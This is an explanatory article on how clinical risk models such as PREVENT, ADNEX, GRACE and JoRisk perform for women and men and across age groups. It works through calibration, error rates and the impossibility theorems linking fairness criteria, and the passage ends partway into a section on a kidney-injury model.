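# Fairness of clinical prediction models by sex and age: measured gaps and the dispute over how to correct them

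## What does a clinical prediction model do, and how is it checked for each group?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that turns facts about a patient into an estimated probability of illness. Doctors use these models to help decide who should take a statin (a drug that lowers cholesterol), who needs further tests, or how extensive an operation should be. Researchers publish thousands of them every year, according to the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, the field's reporting standard (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024). About 65% of US hospitals used tools built on prediction models in 2023 (Neher and Wolfson, 2026, *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*). Many of these models perform differently for women and men, or for younger and older patients. Fairness researchers try to establish how large the differences are, whether they harm anyone,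 and what should change if they do.

Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, while prognostic models estimate the chance that the patient will develop it within a stated period. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction. It matters when checking a model because a doctor can confirm a diagnosis within days but may wait ten years to learn whether a prognosis was right.

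### From patient to treatment

PREVENT, a set of equations that the American Heart Association released in 2023, estimates the risk of heart attack and stroke over the next 10 or 30 years. An example is a 65-year-old woman who has never had either, does not smoke, has no diabetes and takes no medication. Her total cholesterol is 200 mg/dL, of which 50 is the protective HDL kind, her systolic blood pressure is 130 and her kidneys work normally. The ten-year formula for women, as the calculator website MDCalc prints it, starts from −3.82. It adds 0.72 because she is ten years past 55, and 0.03 for her cholesterol. Her blood pressure and kidney function equal the formula's reference values, so they add nothing. The sum is x = −3.07, which the formula eˣ/(1 + eˣ) converts to a probability of 4.4%.

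That 4.4% is her risk score. It guides treatment only once somebody sets a treatment threshold, the risk above which a guideline or clinic acts. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, by Khan and Eaton, lists the steps in the 2026 US cholesterol guideline: from 3% up to 5% the doctor and patient discuss a statin, from 5% the doctor should start one, and from 10% the dose should be high. This woman and her doctor would therefore discuss a statin. The formula for men starts from −3.50 and gives a man with identical measurements a score of 6.1%, so his doctor should start one. If only age changed, he would cross the 5% threshold at about 62 and she at about 67.

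Choosing a threshold also involves a judgment about harm. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 unnecessary interventions for every patient with the disease who is treated, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They argue that the threshold should be based on medical reasoning about those harms, never on which cut-off optimizes a statistic. The choice affects large numbers of people. In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) estimated that replacing the older pooled cohort equations and a 7.5% threshold with PREVENT and a 5% threshold lowers the share of men who take a statin or qualify for one by 4.0 percentage points and raises the share of women by 0.6.

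### Formulas, points, learned models and notes

PREVENT is a regression model, so anyone can read its weights and redo the calculation by hand. A points-based score is simpler, such as CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which doctors use to judge stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point for ages 65 to 74, two for 75 and over, and one for being female. An age cut-off for mammography is simpler still, but Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, count it as an algorithm because it too can suit one group better than another.

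Machine-learned models fit far more flexible patterns to the data. They can rarely be written as an equation that a doctor could print, and Collins and colleagues warn that sometimes even the list of predictors is unclear. Some models take the free text of clinical notes as input. Even if a developer leaves out the sex field, the notes still contain words such as "she" and "this elderly gentleman" that reveal a patient's sex or age.

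### Counting the errors

The same tests apply to all these models. ADNEX, a diagnostic model, estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons use it to choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Van Calster and colleagues applied it to 894 women whose tumours were later classified as benign or malignant. They used the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, so a woman was flagged if her estimated chance of malignancy was 10% or higher. A confusion table compares these flags with the diagnoses.

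| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 296 (true negatives) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

The base rate is the share of the group with cancer, 434 of 894, or 49%. The true positive rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of patients with cancer whom the model flags, 414 of 434, or 95%. The false negative rate is the share of patients with cancer whom it misses, the other 5%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without cancer whom the model flags, 164 of 460, or 36%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have cancer, 414 of 578, or 72%.

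Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the model flags, so it is calculated from diagnoses that nobody has yet when the model runs. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged women who have cancer, which is more useful to a woman who has just been flagged. It also depends heavily on the base rate. If the true and false positive rates stayed the same among 1,000 women of whom only 50 had cancer, the model would flag about 48 women with cancer and about 339 healthy women, and the positive predictive value would drop to 12%.

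To check a model by group, an analyst fills in one such table for each group and compares the rates. ADNEX cannot be compared by sex because all the patients here are women, but Van Calster and colleagues examined its predicted risks separately by menopausal status.

### Good ranking, wrong risks

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank patients across all thresholds, while a confusion table describes only one threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients with a disease scored 30% and 12%, and three without it scored 20%, 8% and 5%. The patient with the disease has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

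The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it at 0.83. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, which has an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its predicted risks by 100 would not change the AUROC, but no woman would then qualify for advanced surgery. ADNEX's original risks were also too low in their data, where 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted.

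Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency, which AUROC does not measure. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should have the outcome. A single patient either has the outcome or does not, so analysts check calibration across many patients with a calibration plot. The plot shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed share of patients with the outcome on the vertical axis. The analyst typically sorts patients by predicted risk into ten equal groups and marks a point for each, or fits a smooth curve. Perfectly calibrated predictions fall on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal, such as one at 10% predicted and 15% observed, means that the model underestimated those patients' risk, while a point below it means that the model overestimated the risk. If the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, the model's low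 predictions are too low and its high predictions are too high.

Poor calibration can change how many people are selected for treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes an older British comparison of two heart-risk scores, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, which had AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776 in a test on 2 million patients. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At a risk threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would have selected 206.

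Miscalibration can also differ by sex even when measures of ranking don't show it. The 2026 study *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* tested three heart-risk models on 15,652 women and 63,845 men in China. It reports how well the models rank patients using the C-index, the counterpart of AUROC for outcomes that take time to appear.

| Model | C-index, women | C-index, men | Average risk, women | Average risk, men |
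|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled cohort equations | 0.735 | 0.675 | 15% too high | 35% too high |
| China-PAR | 0.738 | 0.685 | 48% too high | 18% too high |
| PREVENT | 0.737 | 0.685 | 3% too low | 29% too low |

Within each sex the three models rank patients almost equally well. A clinic choosing on that evidence could toss a coin, and the coin would decide whether women or men got the more inflated risks. (The 3% for women under PREVENT is within the range of chance.)

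A subgroup's calibration result depends on what counts as an event. In *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models*, the European score SCORE2 slightly overestimated men's risk under two definitions of cardiovascular disease and underestimated it under a third. A precise calibration curve also needs at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without, according to a rule of thumb that Van Calster and colleagues repeat. In a group where 3% have the outcome, that means roughly 6,700 people.

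### Four definitions of fairness

Collins and colleagues define a fair model as one that does not discriminate against people on grounds such as age or sex. To test that, an analyst must choose which measure should be equal across groups. Matos and colleagues found 62 such measures in the literature and advise against many of them. Four measures recur throughout the debate. The symbols follow Neher and Wolfson. Z is the group (for example, 0 for women and 1 for men), Y = 1 means that the patient has or develops the outcome, Ŷ = 1 means that the model flags the patient, and ŝ is the risk score.

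| Criterion | In symbols | What it would mean to a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Z=0) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Z=1) | A woman who walks into the clinic has the same chance of a flag as a man. |
| Equal opportunity | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=1, Z=0) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=1, Z=1) | If she has the disease, the model is no likelier to miss it than it would be in a man. |
| Equalised odds | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=y, Z=0) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=y, Z=1) for y = 0 and y = 1 | Equal opportunity holds and, if she is healthy, her chance of a false alarm also matches a healthy man's. |
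| Calibration within groups | E[Y ∣ ŝ, Z=z] = ŝ for every z | A score of 10% means 10 in 100 for women like her, and 10 in 100 for men. |

Suppose 10 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men have a disease. A model flags 8 of the sick women and 16 of the sick men, so the true positive rate is 80% in both groups and equal opportunity holds. It also flags 9 of the 90 healthy women and 8 of the 80 healthy men, so the false positive rate is 10% in both groups and equalised odds hold as well. Demographic parity fails because the model flags 17 women and 24 men. A clinic would have to flag seven more women or seven fewer men, regardless of their health, to achieve it. Even a perfect model would fail demographic parity here, since it would flag 10 women and 20 men.

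Calibration within groups concerns the risk scores rather than the flags. Suppose a model gives everyone a 6% risk of heart attack in a town with equal numbers of women and men, where 4% of the women and 8% of the men go on to have one. The overall rate is 6%, so the calibration plot for the whole town looks perfect. But the women's predicted risks are 50% too high and the men's are too low, which only separate plots for each sex reveal. Neher and Wolfson note that a model generally cannot satisfy all the fairness criteria at once.

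### Sex, gender and age in the data

Most datasets have one field that allows only male or female, labelled inconsistently as sex or gender. Diao and colleagues list sex among PREVENT's inputs and then break down their results by gender, without describing a separate measure of gender. Software for the PREVENT equations also varies, with the input called "gender" in the function *ascvd_10y_prevent* and "sex" in the package *preventr*. It is safer to read such a field as sex and keep the word "gender" for studies that measured or manipulated gender. PREVENT has separate weights for each sex, so changing this entry for the 65-year-old above moves the score from 4.4% to 6.1%. A transgender patient's score therefore depends on which value someone entered.

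Age affects PREVENT's risk estimate in more than one way. It raises the risk directly and also changes the weight of other factors. By the MDCalc coefficients, for example, diabetes multiplies a woman's odds of a heart attack or stroke by about 2.9 at 45 and by 1.8 at 65. The equations accept only ages 30 to 79. To compare age groups, an analyst must also choose how to divide ages into bands. Diao and colleagues separated ages 70 to 75 from 76 to 79, and statin recommendations rose by 34.6 percentage points in the older band. The jump occurred because the 2018 guideline made no risk-based recommendations past 75, not because the arteries change at 76. A single band from 70 to 79 would have blurred it.

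Sex and age also differ from most traits that discrimination law protects. PREVENT's developers removed race, which the pooled cohort equations had used, but kept sex and age. Matos and colleagues accept that some protected characteristics reflect biological differences that are legitimately relevant to health. Khan and Eaton, for example, tell doctors to weigh female-specific warning signs, such as pre-eclampsia and premature menopause, alongside the score. A difference in treatment rates between women and men may therefore reflect a real difference in disease, which makes it harder to interpret as evidence of unfairness.

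Age also differs from sex because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age group. The woman who scores 4.4% at 65 will score 6.1% at 70 with the same cholesterol and blood pressure, and only then qualify for a statin. A rule that offers treatment more readily to older people can therefore treat everyone alike over a whole life, whereas a formula that underestimates women's risk does so for the same women at every age. But some people have a heart attack at 50 and never reach the ages the rule favours. Guidelines also change faster than people age, so people who turned 76 a few years before 2026 were subject to a different rule from those who turn 76 now.

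## Why can one model not have both accurate risks and equal error rates?

When a disease is more common in one group, an accurate model gives more people in that group high scores. If doctors use the same treatment threshold for everyone, they flag a larger share of that group, and usually a larger share of its healthy members too, so the error rates differ even though the scores are accurate.

### Two age groups, two scores

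Suppose a model gives every patient a score of either 5% or 20%, and a clinic treats anyone who scores 10% or higher. Both scores are calibrated in each age group. The groups differ only in how many people get each score. Of 1,000 older patients, 600 score 20% and 400 score 5%. Of 1,000 younger patients, 100 score 20% and 900 score 5%.

| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, develop the disease | 120 | 20 |
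| Flagged, stay healthy | 480 | 80 |
| Not flagged, develop the disease | 20 | 45 |
| Not flagged, stay healthy | 380 | 855 |
| Base rate | 14% | 6.5% |
| True positive rate | 85.7% | 30.8% |
| False positive rate | 55.8% | 8.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 20% |

The model misses 45 of the 65 younger patients who will fall ill. It also leads to unneeded treatment for more than half of healthy older patients, compared with about one in twelve healthy younger patients. Both groups could rightly complain about these errors, even though the model has not misjudged anyone's risk. It misses so many younger patients because most of the disease among the young occurs in people whose risk is low.

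The clinic could try to satisfy the younger patients by raising their true positive rate to 85.7%. It would then need to catch about 56 of their 65 cases instead of 20. The 36 extra cases would have to come from the 900 patients who score 5%. The model gives all 900 the same risk, so the clinic would have to flag about 714 of them at random, and about 679 of those would stay healthy. The younger group's false positive rate would rise from 8.6% to about 81%, far above the older group's, and its positive predictive value would drop to 7%. At a 10% threshold, the limit is nine needless treatments for each patient with the disease. The extra 714 patients would include about 19 needless treatments for each one with the disease, so the change would also lower the group's net benefit (its true positives minus its weighted false positives).

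Lowering the older group's true positive rate to 30.8% works no better. The clinic would flag only about 215 of the 600 older patients who score 20%, and 77 people would no longer be treated before they fell ill. This is called levelling down, which means reaching equality by making a model worse for the better-served group without improving it for the other. The false positive rates would still differ, at 20% for older patients and 8.6% for younger ones.

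A real score has many levels, so the gaps are usually smaller than in this cohort, but they arise in the same way.

### An identity that ties the error rates together

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the base rate, the two error rates and the positive predictive value are linked in any group. Take N patients with base rate p, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. The number of true positives is N × p × (1 − FNR), and the number of false positives is N × (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, false positives divided by true positives must equal (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting the two counts into that ratio and rearranging gives

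FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The formula gives 0.14/0.86 × 0.8/0.2 × 0.857 = 0.558 for the older patients and 0.065/0.935 × 0.8/0.2 × 0.308 = 0.086 for the younger ones. Both values match the table.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the only term on the right that differs between them is p/(1 − p), the odds of disease. The odds are 0.163 among the old and 0.070 among the young, so the false positive rate would be 2.3 times as high among older patients. The two rates can be equal only if the model makes no false positives or detects nobody with the disease.

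Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The company that made the score replied that its PPV was the same for both groups. Both findings could be true, because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, and with rates that differ, a score with equal PPV must have some gap in its error rates.

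The identity concerns PPV, which differs slightly from calibration. PPV is the average risk of the patients above the threshold. If flagged older patients have an average risk of 40% and flagged younger patients 25%, their PPVs differ even though each score is accurate. In the invented cohort, PPV and calibration coincide because only one score is above the threshold. Another argument is needed to show that calibration itself conflicts with equal error rates.

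### The theorem on average scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, supplied one. They worked with the scores themselves, before anybody applies a threshold, and considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the disease get the same average score in both groups.
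- Balance for the negative class: healthy people get the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are a version of equalised odds for scores instead of flags. The theorem is that a model can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

The invented cohort meets the first condition and fails the other two. Among patients who develop the disease, the average score is 17.9% for older patients and 9.6% for younger ones. Among those who do not develop it, the averages are 13.4% for older patients and 6.3% for younger ones.

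The proof needs little more than adding up the scores. In a calibrated group the scores sum to the number of people who get the disease. For the older patients, 600 × 0.20 + 400 × 0.05 = 140, and 140 of them fall ill. Let x be the average score of the healthy and y the average score of the sick. Then the sum per patient is

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

For the older group this is x = 0.163(1 − y), and for the younger group x = 0.070(1 − y). The balance conditions require the same x and the same y in both equations. The two equations are straight lines that cross only at y = 1 and x = 0, which means perfect prediction, with every sick patient scoring 100% and every healthy one 0%. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and the conflict disappears. A model could then satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, though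 these scores would not distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

The proof holds however the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies to human judgment and to models that never see which group a patient belongs to. Their medical example is a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women. Such a test must misstate the probabilities for at least one sex, give higher average risks to healthy people of one sex than of the other, or give higher average risks to carriers of one sex than of the other.

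According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), other researchers have since shown that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration, and that demographic parity conflicts with both calibration and equal error rates. The paper also proves that when base rates differ, removing all information about group from a model's inputs, both overall and among patients with the same outcome, leaves nothing useful for prediction. Training a model to have equal errors doesn't remove the conflict either. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) found that penalising differences between groups during training worsened performance within nearly all the groups.

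### What can still be combined with calibration

A developer who insists on calibration can still achieve part of equalised odds. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) proved in *On Fairness and Calibration* that the developer can equalise only one further quantity between groups: the average score of the sick, the average score of the healthy, or a single weighted sum of the two kinds of error. Equalising any two of these would again require perfect prediction.

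In their method, the developer withholds information by replacing the scores of a random share of the better-served group with that group's base rate. These patients are chosen at random, so they fall ill at the base rate and the scores stay calibrated, but the scores separate the sick from the healthy less well.

Suppose a better model for younger patients raised the average score of those who are sick from 9.6% to 15%. To lower the average for sick older patients from 17.9% to 15%, the developer would have to give about 74% of older patients a flat score of 14%. Since 14% is above the clinic's threshold, the clinic would treat all of them, including those whose true score was 5%, and younger patients would gain nothing from the change.

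Pleiss and colleagues themselves object that the method only harms one group and chooses whom to harm at random. They also prove that no other calibrated solution has fewer errors. In some cohorts, including the original one, no solution exists. Even if the developer gave all 1,000 older patients a risk of 14%, the average for the sick among them would still exceed the 9.6% average for sick younger patients. Equalising the averages of the healthy fails too, because even a risk of 6.5% for every younger patient would be far below the 13.4% average for healthy older patients.

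Pleiss and colleagues also tried the method on heart-disease data from 906 adults, comparing the middle-aged with seniors. They counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. By that measure the model already performed about equally well for both groups, so they had to change very little. But the two groups still had different kinds of error, since only the weighted sum was equal.

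Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, required calibrated scores but equal error rates only for the flags, using one threshold for everybody. The two earlier results do not rule out this less restrictive combination if the model's inputs are informative enough.

In the invented cohort, if the predicted risks are accurate, flagged younger patients must have an average risk of at least 10%. With a base rate of 6.5%, that requires a true positive rate at least 1.60 times the false positive rate. Equal error rates would require the same ratio in the older group, but the highest the model can reach there is 85.7/55.8, or 1.54. The model therefore cannot have both accurate risks and equal error rates in this cohort, though it falls only slightly short. Better predictors would raise the ratio, which is a reason to collect more data about patients rather than remove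 data a model already uses.

Even when a model can combine accurate risks with equal error rates, PPV becomes unequal between groups and the method needs some randomisation of scores. In a lending example, Reich and Vijaykumar equalised only the true positive rates of more and less educated applicants, which moved from 79.5% and 66.1% respectively to 72.7% for both. The scores stayed calibrated and the lender's losses rose by about 3%, but creditworthy applicants in the more educated group were less likely to get a loan than before.

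### Emergency admissions by age

Hospital admission from an emergency department is a real case with a wide gap in base rates. Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, built a model that predicts whether a patient will be admitted or sent home, using what staff know within two hours of arrival, such as vital signs, triage category and medications, but no laboratory results. They trained it on 309,926 visits to a US teaching hospital and tested it on 77,481 later ones. They set the threshold at 34.9% for everyone, the value that best balanced sensitivity and PPV in the training data.

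| | 65 and over | Under 65 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 28,357 | 49,124 | 35,331 | 42,150 |
| Base rate (admitted) | 56.2% | 31.5% | 43.0% | 38.4% |
| AUROC | 0.809 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| True positive rate | 86.6% | 74.7% | 81.6% | 79.9% |
| False positive rate | 43.8% | 31.6% | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 71.7% | 52.0% | 63.2% | 59.3% |

The model ranks older and younger patients almost equally well, as measured by AUROC. But at the shared threshold, it misses 25% of the younger patients who are admitted and 13% of the older ones. It also gives false alarms for 32% of the younger patients who go home and 44% of the older ones. This is the same pattern as in the invented cohort, and Şakiroğlu and Çolak attribute it to the difference in base rates.

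That explanation is plausible, but they report good calibration only for all patients together, not by age, so some of the gap could come from inaccurate risks in one age group. A simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rules out this cause by using scores that are calibrated by construction, in groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. The group with the higher base rate still has more false positives and fewer false negatives at every shared threshold. Different base rates alone can therefore produce such a gap.

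Şakiroğlu and Çolak also tried separate thresholds, 48.4% for older patients and 27.1% for younger ones. The true positive rates became 81.9% and 79.8%, and the false positive rates 36.4% and 33.6%. This narrowed the gaps from about 12 percentage points to between 2 and 3. Changing a threshold doesn't change the scores, so a calibrated model would stay calibrated. But the hospital would no longer treat equal risks equally. It would flag a 40-year-old with a 30% risk but not a 70-year-old with a 40% risk.

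The reported rates can also be used to roughly check calibration for younger patients. Lowering their threshold from 34.9% to 27.1% puts about 794 more patients who were admitted and 665 more who were not above the threshold. So about 54% of younger patients with scores in that range were admitted, compared with the roughly 30% expected if the model were calibrated. Either the model underestimated their risk or one of the published rates is wrong. The same calculation for older patients with scores between 34.9% and 48.4% gives 45%, which is consistent with calibration.

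### How close is close enough?

In the same study, error rates differed much less between men and women, whose base rates are 4.6 points apart. With one shared threshold, both error rates differ by less than 2 points. Few clinics would care about a difference that small, and the theorems as stated so far rule out only exact equality.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, relaxed the requirement from exact to approximate equality. They searched a grid of possible values for combinations in which the false positive rate, the false negative rate and PPV each differ between groups by no more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart. They found more when base rates were near 50%, so groups with base rates of 40% and 50% had more possible combinations than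 groups with base rates of 10% and 20%.

The arithmetic permits these combinations, but that does not show that anyone can build a model that achieves them. Bell and colleagues also tested real datasets, but they searched for a suitable set of people using known outcomes, which a model does not have when it runs. Even with this information, they found no selection that satisfied all the constraints without reducing PPV for one outcome in a Ukrainian language exam (rates of 4.3% among female students and 10.7% among male students). In data on 520 patients from a diabetes hospital in Bangladesh, where 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the disease, the search succeeded only when the model flagged between 5% and 10% of patients.

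Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a model meets their three conditions to within a small relative error, then either it predicts almost perfectly or the groups' base rates are close. In the second case, the base rates can be at most about 10 percentage points apart for an error of 1%, and about 32 for an error of 5%. Women's and men's base rates very rarely differ by more than 32 points, but for many pairs of groups within that limit, a model will still fail to meet the conditions.

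Chouldechova's identity is more useful for comparing a particular pair of groups, because it shows that the ratio of their odds of the outcome matters more than the percentage-point difference in their base rates. For men and women in the emergency department, that ratio is 1.2. In the earlier example of a town where 4% of women and 8% of men have a heart attack, the base rates are slightly closer, at 4 points apart, but the ratio is 2.1. If a model flagged 60% of future heart attacks in each sex and had a PPV of 15% in each, its false positive rate would have to be 14% for women and 30% for men. Outcomes this rare are typical of preventive heart care, so a difference of a few points in base rates there can force a large difference in error rates.

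## How large are the gaps between women and men in risk models?

A model can rank patients by risk more accurately within one sex than the other, give one sex less accurate risk estimates, or make more errors for one sex at the treatment threshold. These gaps need not favour the same sex. A recent heart-risk model from Jordan ranks women by risk much more accurately than it ranks men, yet it misses 24% of the women who fall ill and only 10% of the men who do.

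### Ranked better, missed more often

Moshawih, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2026) built this model, JoRisk, from the records of Jordan's public health system for 2018 to 2022 (*Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning*). It predicts whether a person without cardiovascular disease will develop it within about five years. Its inputs are age, sex, blood pressure, other illnesses and the medicines that pharmacies dispensed. For the final version, the researchers chose 4,672 patients so that exactly half had developed the disease. They trained the model on 3,737 of them and tested it on the other 935.

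Women make up 40.2% of the patients who developed the disease and 68.6% of those who did not. If the test group had the same mix, the published rates translate into roughly these numbers of people:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.854 | 0.757 |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 51% |
| Developed the disease (estimate) | 188 | 280 |
| Of these, missed | 45 | 28 |
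| Stayed free of it (estimate) | 320 | 147 |
| Of these, flagged | 64 | 75 |

The AUROC compares women only with women and men only with men, so it isn't affected by one sex having higher scores overall, but the error rates are. About 66% of the men and 37% of the women in the test group developed the disease, and sex is one of the model's four most influential predictors, so men's scores are generally high. About 77% of men score above the 48.4% threshold, including half of the healthy men, compared with about 41% of women. Because the model flags so many men, it misses few who develop the disease.

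A lower threshold for women would catch more of their cases, but it would also flag more healthy women. A rough calculation from the AUROC suggests that catching 90% of cases would mean flagging about 40% of healthy women instead of 20%. The trade-off between detected cases and false positives would still be better for women than it is for men.

Moshawih and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these differences in their text. With the estimated group sizes, a standard formula gives intervals of 0.04 to 0.16 for the AUROC gap of 0.10, and 7 to 21 points for the 14-point gap in true positive rates. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain either gap, though the size of both is uncertain.

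The researchers call calibration "acceptable in both groups", but this result is harder to use because the predicted risks match a dataset in which half the patients fall ill. In the one dataset where they kept the natural frequency, about 5% did. At that rate, a JoRisk score of 48% would correspond to a real risk of about 5%, and a doctor who took the score at face value would overestimate the risk tenfold for both sexes. The positive predictive values would also drop, from about 69% to 10% for women and from 77% to 15% for men.

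The researchers call the over-flagging of men a limitation to resolve before the tool guides care. They suggest separate thresholds, recalibration by group and continued monitoring. If calibration is already acceptable in both sexes, recalibration will change little, because the error rates differ for another reason.

### The GRACE score and its replacement

Doctors already use the GRACE (Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events) score to guide treatment, so its gaps matter more. The score estimates the chance that a patient with a suspected heart attack will die in hospital. For patients whose electrocardiogram lacks the "ST elevation" typical of a major blockage, guidelines recommend early invasive treatment if this risk is above 3%. In this treatment, usually done within a day, doctors examine the heart's arteries through a catheter and reopen them if necessary.

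The GRACE 2.0 score uses eight inputs: age, heart rate, blood pressure, signs of heart failure, creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), cardiac arrest, changes in the electrocardiogram, and troponin (a marker of heart damage). It does not use sex, and most of the patients in the original data were men. *Sex-specific evaluation and redevelopment of the GRACE score* (Wenzl, Kraler and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 420,781 patients in the UK and Switzerland, about 36% of them women.

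The AUROC of GRACE 2.0 for death in hospital was 0.86 in men and 0.82 in women. With so many patients, the uncertainty is at most 0.01 either way. GRACE 2.0 also underestimated deaths in both sexes, and by more in women. It therefore performed worse in women on both measures, unlike in Jordan.

In the UK data, the median predicted risk was higher for women (2.5%) than for men (1.7%), but the score still underestimated women's risk. In hospital, 5.8% of the women died, compared with 3.9% of the men. As a result, many women whose true risk was above 3% fell below the threshold for early treatment.

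Creatinine is one plausible reason. Women normally have less of it in their blood, so the same value means worse kidney function in a woman than in a man. In the UK, median creatinine was lower in women than in men (0.9 against 1.1 mg/dL), but so was the median filtration rate by a measure that adjusts for sex (62 against 73). GRACE 2.0 used the raw creatinine value, so it overestimated women's kidney function.

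Wenzl and colleagues also report larger average prediction errors in women and more deaths among the women whom the score placed in the lower-risk group. Both figures tend to rise when more people die, so they are weaker evidence of a fault in the score than the calibration curve is.

The researchers then built GRACE 3.0. They kept the old score's eight inputs, added its estimate as a ninth, and trained one machine-learning model on women and another on men. The training data covered 309,083 patients from England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

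| AUROC for death in hospital | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE 2.0, UK and Switzerland | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| GRACE 3.0, UK patients held back for testing | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| GRACE 3.0, Switzerland | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Performance improved for both sexes, but the gap stayed at 0.04. A shortage of women in the data can hardly explain the gap, since the women's model was trained on about 112,000 women. The eight variables may predict death less well in women. The women were also older and slightly closer together in age (the middle half were 66 to 84, compared with 58 to 79 for men), and similar patients are harder to rank by risk.

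Calibration improved, which changed who counted as high-risk. The percentages below are shares of all patients of that sex.

| | Moved up to high risk | Moved down from high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Women, UK | 7.9% | 2.7% |
| Men, UK | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| Women, Switzerland | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| Men, Switzerland | 2.2% | 7.2% |

In the UK, the main effect was to classify more women as high-risk. In Switzerland, the number of high-risk women hardly changed and the number of high-risk men fell. According to Wenzl and colleagues, the death rate in the lower-risk group did not rise for either sex, so the men who moved into that group don't appear to have been in more danger than their new classification indicates.

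In October 2025, Wenzl, Kofoed and colleagues reported a larger test in *Extension of the GRACE score for non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome*. They applied GRACE 3.0 to 209,009 patients in seven countries and found an AUROC of 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.91). This was 0.02 higher than the old score's, and the improvement was similar in women and men. Average calibration varied a good deal between countries, so a hospital would still need to check the predicted risks against outcomes in its own patients.

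A high risk of death does not guarantee a large benefit from early treatment, so the women who moved up will not necessarily live longer. In the 2025 study, the researchers also developed a model of that benefit on part of a Danish randomised trial and tested it on the remaining 1,036 patients. Those with a high predicted benefit had fewer deaths and heart complications when they were treated early (a hazard ratio of 0.60), while the others had no measurable benefit (1.06). The high-benefit patients were younger, had lower creatinine and were more often women. Old age and high creatinine raise the predicted risk of death, so the two models select rather different people.

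*Age and sex differences in the efficacy of early invasive strategy* compared results for men and women among stable patients below the GRACE high-risk threshold. Early treatment was associated with about half the risk of death in men (risk ratio 0.51, interval 0.29 to 0.88) and no visible reduction in women (1.15, interval 0.48 to 2.72). This difference cannot establish that women benefit less, because the women's interval is wide enough to include the men's result.

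### Too few women in the training data?

*A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury* (Tomašev et al., 2019) describes the best-known case of a model built mostly on men, a kidney-injury model from the AI company DeepMind. The study used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, about 6% of whom were women. The model predicted 56% of episodes of acute kidney injury in hospital up to 48 hours ahead, with two false alerts for each correct one. The model and the tests of it are old by AI standards, but they remain useful because other researchers examined the likely cause of the gap between women and men.

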